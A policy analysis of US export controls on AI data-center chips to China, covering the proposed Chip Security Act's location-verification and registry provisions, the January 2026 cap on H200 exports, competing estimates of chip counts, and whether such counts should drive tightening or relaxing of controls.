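Congress is considering making location checks mandatory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Huizenga's office. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures proposed for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

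On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defense bill negotiated between the House and Senate. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It also reported that the House could vote that week, so the requirements were close to passing but not yet law.

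*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a detailed version in June, though negotiators may have changed it since. It requires a "chip security mechanism" in each data center chip or computer under 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" entries that is exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must be able to reliably show whether the item has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the Commerce Secretary names.

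The definition covers much more than devices, despite the name. Periodic audits, inventories and delay checks would all count. So would regular statements from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. In Malaysia, for example, Microsoft might only have to vouch for its chips, while a little-known local company might have to accept delay checks and visits.

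The requirement suits delay checks fairly well, since showing that a chip isn't in China is easier than giving its address. For a national count, the more important provision lets Commerce keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user. Commerce could also require designers, sellers, distributors and others in the supply chain to provide this information. The amendment essentially authorizes Commerce to create a registry but doesn't require it to.

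The deadlines are long by the standards of the AI industry. If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have until July 29, 2027 to recommend mechanisms, September 27 to propose regulations and December 31 to finish them. The requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so a chip already in a Malaysian data center would apparently be unaffected until someone moved or sold it.

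Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, worries that companies could move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive. If chips are missing, the owner seems more likely to use the time to bring equipment in, either borrowed chips or replicas. Surprise inspections would help in both cases, and nothing in the June text prevents Commerce from requiring them.

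### Security, sovereignty, privacy and cost

Some buyers fear that a chip that can report its location could also spy on them or shut down on command. The June text says that the section doesn't direct Commerce to require chips to have a kill switch, to stop working outside a permitted area, or to include anything that meaningfully weakens their cybersecurity. It doesn't ban such requirements, though, and Commerce might try to impose them under other powers. A delay check doesn't need remote control of the chip or access to the owner's data. But any software that answers outside messages can have bugs, so independent experts should examine it before millions of chips run it. Buyers who still don't trust it could choose physical audits instead, if Commerce allowed it.

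Foreign governments may reasonably ask why American officials should inspect buildings in their countries. The US answers that "the law follows the goods", but BIS can do little on foreign soil without the host government's help. Its strongest leverage is over future sales, because it can refuse to license more chips for a country that refuses inspections. This works as long as buyers want American chips more than they mind the conditions, so it works less well as Huawei's chips improve. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they harmed US competitiveness, but Commerce would also have to make findings about national security and the supply of foreign chips, and give Congress 30 days' notice.

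Beijing objects to the whole package of chip measures. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains.

On privacy, Scher and Thiergart point out that on-chip checks may reveal only a chip's general location and don't require anyone to enter the building. A registry is more intrusive because it links that location to an owner. It would also be an attractive target for hackers, since a complete copy would show where the world's AI data centers are. BIS could keep customer names separate from chip identities and ask most owners only to show that their chips aren't in a prohibited country. Under the June text, Commerce must also explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or keep data within their borders.

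Industry and its critics disagree about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. His account comes from an MIT Technology Review interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The H100 prototype suggests that basic delay checks are feasible, but it doesn't show how well they would work if someone tried to fool them.

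The government's costs would be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require 10 more BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year, and cost $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the estimate doesn't appear to include a new team of traveling inspectors.

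The office also expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only the duty to give Commerce information, and only for companies that don't need an export license. It excludes what licensed exporters would spend on audits and delay checks, because the office's legal definition of a mandate doesn't include conditions attached to a license.

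## Using counts to tighten or relax controls

BIS can move a performance threshold, cap how many chips a country may buy, change which countries need licenses, approve a buyer in advance, or stop collecting a report. Better chip counts could improve all of these decisions. The January 2026 policy on H200s already requires a count, since it caps exports to China at half the number American customers have received for domestic use. But in the biggest recent decisions, trade negotiations and industrial policy seem to have mattered more than any count.

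### What evidence would justify a change

| Decision | Evidence for tightening | Evidence for relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | buyers train large models on chips just below the limit | Chinese factories make comparable chips in volume |
| Cap on total volume | China's computing power is growing faster than America's | the American lead is widening and exported chips stay where they should |
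| List of countries | imports far exceed the chips inspectors can find | inspectors keep finding nearly every chip in random samples |
| Trusted buyer | the operator can't explain gaps in its inventory | several inventories match deliveries and inspections |
| Reporting duty | filings have led to investigations | another record holds the same information, or nobody uses the filings |

Officials using these counts also need to know how many inspections were done. Suppose BIS inspects 10 data centers in Thailand one year and finds chips missing at one of them. The next year it inspects 40 and finds chips missing at three. The number of sites with missing chips has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 percent to 7.5 percent. If BIS tightened controls because of the higher count, it would be penalizing Thailand for allowing more inspections.

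Prices are a useful check on counts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese buyers evidently couldn't get as many servers as they wanted. But the price doesn't show which government was responsible for the shortage, and both were restricting supply by then.

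BIS has good reason to consider dropping some reports. The agency has lost about a fifth of its licensing staff, and its turnaround time has risen to 76 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. An employee who processes reports that nobody reads could be reviewing license applications instead. But a report may deter misconduct without ever producing a case, so a lack of investigations isn't enough to show that it is useless. BIS could start with reports that duplicate information it gets elsewhere.

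### The cap on H200 exports

Under the January rule, an exporter who wants case-by-case review must show that:

exports to China and Macau ≤ 50% × shipments to US customers for use in the United States

Both quantities cover one product, such as the H200, and the regulation measures them in aggregate TPP. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap as a share of "total product shipped". The two versions give the same result for chips with identical specifications.

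The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. It counts shipments, so it doesn't fall when an American owner scraps a chip or sells it abroad. It also doesn't account for the computing power China already has from Huawei, smugglers or rented data centers.

The applicant supplies the evidence that the volume cap is met. The American laboratory that tests the chips checks their performance but not the volume. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Nvidia can add up its own sales, but a server builder applying for a license would need figures from Nvidia and every other exporter. BIS sees all the applications, so it can keep the running total better than any applicant.

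BIS hasn't published the total, so outsiders have had to estimate it. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts with about 2 million H200s sold and assumes that 85 percent went to US customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X brings the result to about 890,000 H200 equivalents. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire assumes that all 2 million H200s went to American customers and calculates a cap of about 1 million. The cap applies to each product separately, so approving more products would allow more chips to be exported. CNAS calculates that exports could reach 2.3 million H200 equivalents if BIS licensed every newly eligible chip, including the H100.

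Analysts also disagree about how much the cap will grow. CNAS expected it to stay about the same because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, expected it to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter. Nine months of growth at that rate would add 450,000 chips, more than half of CNAS's original figure.

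CNAS estimates that exports at the cap would be roughly twice China's expected chip production in 2026, while IFP estimates about four times. IFP starts with a somewhat larger cap, but most of the difference comes from its lower estimate of Chinese production. CNAS averaged two forecasts of that production, equivalent to roughly 230,000 and about 560,000 H200s.

BIS says the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, but it doesn't explain why it chose 50 percent. McGuire notes that applying the same formula to Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 the following year could allow the sale of 2.5 million of those chips. China would then gain far more computing power under the same ratio.

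### Exported chips that China didn't install

At first, there were no sales for the cap to limit. In February, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The next month, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering a second limit, on sales to each buyer, that would also count MI325 chips. By May, the US government had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies.

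In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) puts the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten full allowances would total a million chips, which is above CNAS's estimate of the cap, while ten allowances of 75,000 would have stayed below it.

Beijing then limited imports much more tightly than Washington had limited exports. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were awaiting shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland in early November, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If exporters sent the 600,000 chips there under license, they had used about 70 percent of the 850,000 that CNAS thought the cap allowed, although few of the chips were running in China.

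Nvidia's reported sales make the stockpile harder to explain. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25. IAPS's estimate of tariff revenue implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in other quarters or not yet been paid for part of the stockpile, or Reuters' two sources may be wrong. BIS should be able to find out, because every H200 that qualified for the January policy had to be shipped from the United States with an export declaration.

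Kress also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. An official looking only at falling exports might conclude that American controls had tightened, when the Chinese government was the more likely cause.

### When the estimate decides the license

Suppose exporters have already sent 600,000 H200s to China, and a company applies to send another 200,000, for a total of 800,000. BIS knows Nvidia has sold 2 million H200s worldwide but isn't sure how many went into American data centers.

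| Share used in the United States | US total | Cap | Decision on 200,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | over the cap by 50,000 |
| 85% | 1,700,000 | 850,000 | within the cap |
| 90% | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | within the cap |

The decision changes at 80 percent. BIS's best guess is 85 percent, so it would approve the application if it ignored the uncertainty. But an American cloud company might have bought 100,000 of the chips in Texas and installed them in Ireland. Removing those chips from the American total would lower the cap by 50,000.

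BIS could approve 150,000 chips now, which is within the cap in all three cases, and hold back the other 50,000 until Nvidia's largest customers confirm where their chips are. Holding those back would delay $1.5 billion of sales, at $30,000 per chip. If BIS approved all 200,000 and later found that the true share was 75 percent, China would have 50,000 more chips than the rule allows.

### A threshold that moves with China's chips

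Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a different system in an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He objected to setting the limit relative to American chips, such as by selling China the fourth-best one, and proposed tying it to what China can make for itself.

Under Moolenaar's plan for a "rolling technical threshold", BIS would allow only chips that are at most a "marginal improvement" over the most advanced chip China can produce at a commercially relevant scale. It would compare chips on total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The threshold would draw on an annual assessment by the intelligence agencies, made with medium or high confidence.

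He also proposed keeping China's total computing power, including its domestic production and the chips sold to it, at or below 10 percent of America's. BIS could refuse a license for an otherwise acceptable chip if the sale would add too much to that total. He warned that without such a limit, sales of many chips that each fall below the control thresholds could together undermine the controls.

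That worry now looks reasonable. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. The January cap doesn't cover these cards, and at an assumed TPP of 2,000 each, 3 million of them would have the processing power of about 380,000 H200s.

The letter doesn't define a marginal improvement as a percentage or commercial scale as a number of chips. It also has no rule for a chip that is better on one measure and worse on another. The H20, for example, has about a fifth of the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C but about 25 percent more memory bandwidth, based on SemiAnalysis's figures for the Huawei chip. The H200 has about 30 percent more TPP and 50 percent more bandwidth than the 910C. BIS could count both, one or neither of these Nvidia chips as a marginal improvement.

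The 910C may not be the right benchmark. In a second letter to Lutnick that December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that Huawei could meet China's demand only by illegally obtaining chips from Taiwan. If most 910Cs contain dies from TSMC, the best chip China can make domestically at commercial scale may be weaker, and the threshold should be lower. Analysts would have to find out where the dies came from as well as how many accelerators Huawei sold.

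The ceiling needs even more information. BIS would have to estimate China's production, legal imports and smuggled chips, along with America's total. It would also have to decide whether to include Chinese companies' data centers abroad. For rented chips, Moolenaar separately proposed that American cloud companies apply the same performance threshold to Chinese customers and keep logs of their computing jobs.

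Whether China would have been over the ceiling at the end of 2025 depends on whether smuggled chips count. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of roughly 22 million H100 equivalents at that time, with about 16 million in the United States and 2 million in China. Ten percent of the American total would be 1.6 million, so China would already have been over the ceiling and BIS couldn't have approved any more chips. Excluding the 660,000 that Epoch thinks smugglers brought in would put China at about 1.3 million, leaving room for about 300,000 more. The letter mentions "chips sold into China" but doesn't say whether that includes smuggled ones.

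Moolenaar compared the 200,000 chips that Commerce expected Huawei to make in 2025 with about 14 million that American companies were deploying. The second figure looks high. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware from February through October that year would buy about 3.7 million chips at $30,000 each. The 14 million, if correct, presumably includes many smaller or in-house chips. An export ceiling based on that figure could allow hundreds of thousands of extra chips to be exported.

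The system would also give Beijing a reason to mislead American analysts. Exaggerating the quality of its best chip would raise the performance threshold, and hiding how many it had would leave more room under the ceiling. A chip can look impressive in a demonstration long before a factory can make it in volume, so the intelligence agencies would need evidence from factories and customers as well as Huawei's announcements.

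### The H20 decisions

The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed itself in July, assuring Nvidia that it would grant them.

Both sides could cite counts, including IFP's estimate of roughly a million H20s in China and Commerce's projection of Huawei's production. Moolenaar objected to the July reversal because the H20 was better than anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in memory, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). Huawei's low projected production supported his case, since it meant Chinese companies couldn't easily replace the H20. A supporter of sales could use the same projection to argue for supplying China's developers with American chips before Huawei caught up.

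The administration's public explanation for the reversal was about trade and did not require knowing how many H20s China had. Lutnick told CNBC in July that the chips were part of a deal with China involving rare-earth magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed China sales.

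Officials didn't publish a count that would have justified both the April restriction and the July reversal. They may have looked at classified counts before either decision, and their stated worry in April about a Chinese supercomputer suggests they were thinking about large groups of chips. After the reversal, Chinese authorities discouraged purchases, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

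The H200 decision that December followed a similar pattern. It came after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen America's technology ecosystem. Three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*) that Kessler later pressed staff to approve licenses faster. The policy's cap relies on a count, but there is no sign that a count led officials to adopt the policy.

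### The worldwide licensing draft

In early 2026, Commerce considered a draft rule that would have required permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, to any country. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) and Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on the draft in March. The draft would have replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, which had exempted close allies from most restrictions.

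The terms that Alper and Nellis describe depended on the number of chips. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 might have needed a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to keep them from joining a larger cluster. A foreign company wanting up to 100,000 would have needed its government to give assurances to Washington. For up to 200,000, American officials might also have visited the site. Above that, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

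These numbers are planned purchases, which BIS can get from an application without knowing how many chips a country already has. They are also a crude measure of computing power, at least as Reuters describes them. An order for 100,000 GB300 processors has almost four times the TPP of an order for 100,000 H100s, but both would apparently fall in the same tier.

Some of the conditions, such as monitoring and site visits, would help officials check that chips hadn't been diverted to China. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, told Reuters that the rule could help with this, but he also worried that its worldwide scope would give the administration leverage over allies for purposes other than security. Requiring a friendly country to invest in US data centers wouldn't help officials find missing chips.

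Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, just over two weeks after a government website listed it as under review. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) says the website gave no reason. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule had only ever been a draft, while a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about AI supremacy and national security. Nobody has publicly attributed the withdrawal to new evidence about chip numbers.

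The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program three days later. Fudan University researchers describe it as a separate initiative, run by a different agency within Commerce. In November, BIS adopted license requirements for five countries that were far narrower than the draft's. It cited diversion risks there, which is closer to a decision based on evidence, but it didn't publish chip counts for those countries.

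### Should controls change with the evidence?

BIS needs to review its limits regularly because chips improve, developers learn to do more with less computing power, and Chinese factories may eventually make something as good as the product BIS is withholding. Regular reviews would let BIS drop restrictions that have become pointless and catch new products designed to get around the rest. Officials would also have to explain what they expected a control to achieve.

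McGuire prefers a fixed policy of denying China all AI chips. Officials can apply it without estimating American sales or judging Alibaba's promises about its customers. Companies also know what to expect, and a lobbyist can't get a license by producing a more favorable estimate. A flexible policy gives buyers a reason to stockpile whenever they expect it to tighten, and those extra orders make the count harder to interpret.

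Lost sales are the main economic argument against strict controls. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that selling to China takes money from Chinese competitors and pays for American research into better chips. ITIF's earlier *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that cutting companies off from the whole Chinese market does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

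This argument is weaker while chips are scarce. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced manufacturing capacity was about three times short of demand. If Nvidia can use the same capacity to make chips for Microsoft, refusing a Chinese order may cost it little. Refusing an order for chips already built for China can cost it more, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off in 2025 showed. BIS should therefore ask how many chips the seller could redirect, since the loss can be much smaller than the value of the refused order.

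Whether American chips replace Chinese ones also depends on supply. Suppose Huawei can make 400,000 accelerators a year and customers want a million. Selling China 300,000 American chips would then add 300,000 to China's total, because Huawei would still sell everything it made. If Huawei could make a million, the same exports might replace 300,000 Huawei chips and add almost nothing. CNAS assumes in its estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, which makes the first case more likely for now.

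Beijing's behavior is some evidence for ITIF's side. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference. Officials would have little reason to protect Huawei's market if they thought American chips did not threaten it. Counting Huawei's unsold stock would help settle the question. If that stock grew when more H200s arrived, American chips were probably replacing Chinese ones.

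Any rule based on a count gives people a reason to manipulate it. Under the January cap, every two additional H200s sold for use in the United States allow one more to go to China. A seller could discount old chips to an American buyer who barely needs them, and the cap would rise even if the chips stayed in a warehouse. If BIS promised to remove a country from its license list when inspectors found fewer missing chips, that country's government would have a reason to make inspections difficult. Random checks and penalties for false figures would help, but BIS would need staff to carry them out.

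The strongest reason for caution is that BIS can't recall chips once they have been exported. IAPS points out that the H200 has no kill switch, and that a company that can buy hundreds of thousands at once has little to fear from losing future deliveries. If BIS concluded next year that the January cap had been too high, it could refuse new licenses, but the chips already in China would keep working.

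BIS could keep more leverage by licensing chips in installments. A Chinese company approved for 75,000 H200s might get 15,000 first, then another 15,000 after its chips passed a location check and BIS had reviewed its customers. The system would work better if BIS announced in advance what would stop the next shipment, such as 1 percent of the chips failing to respond to the location check. These checks would catch large movements of hardware more easily than misuse by a permitted customer, which could go unnoticed through all five installments.
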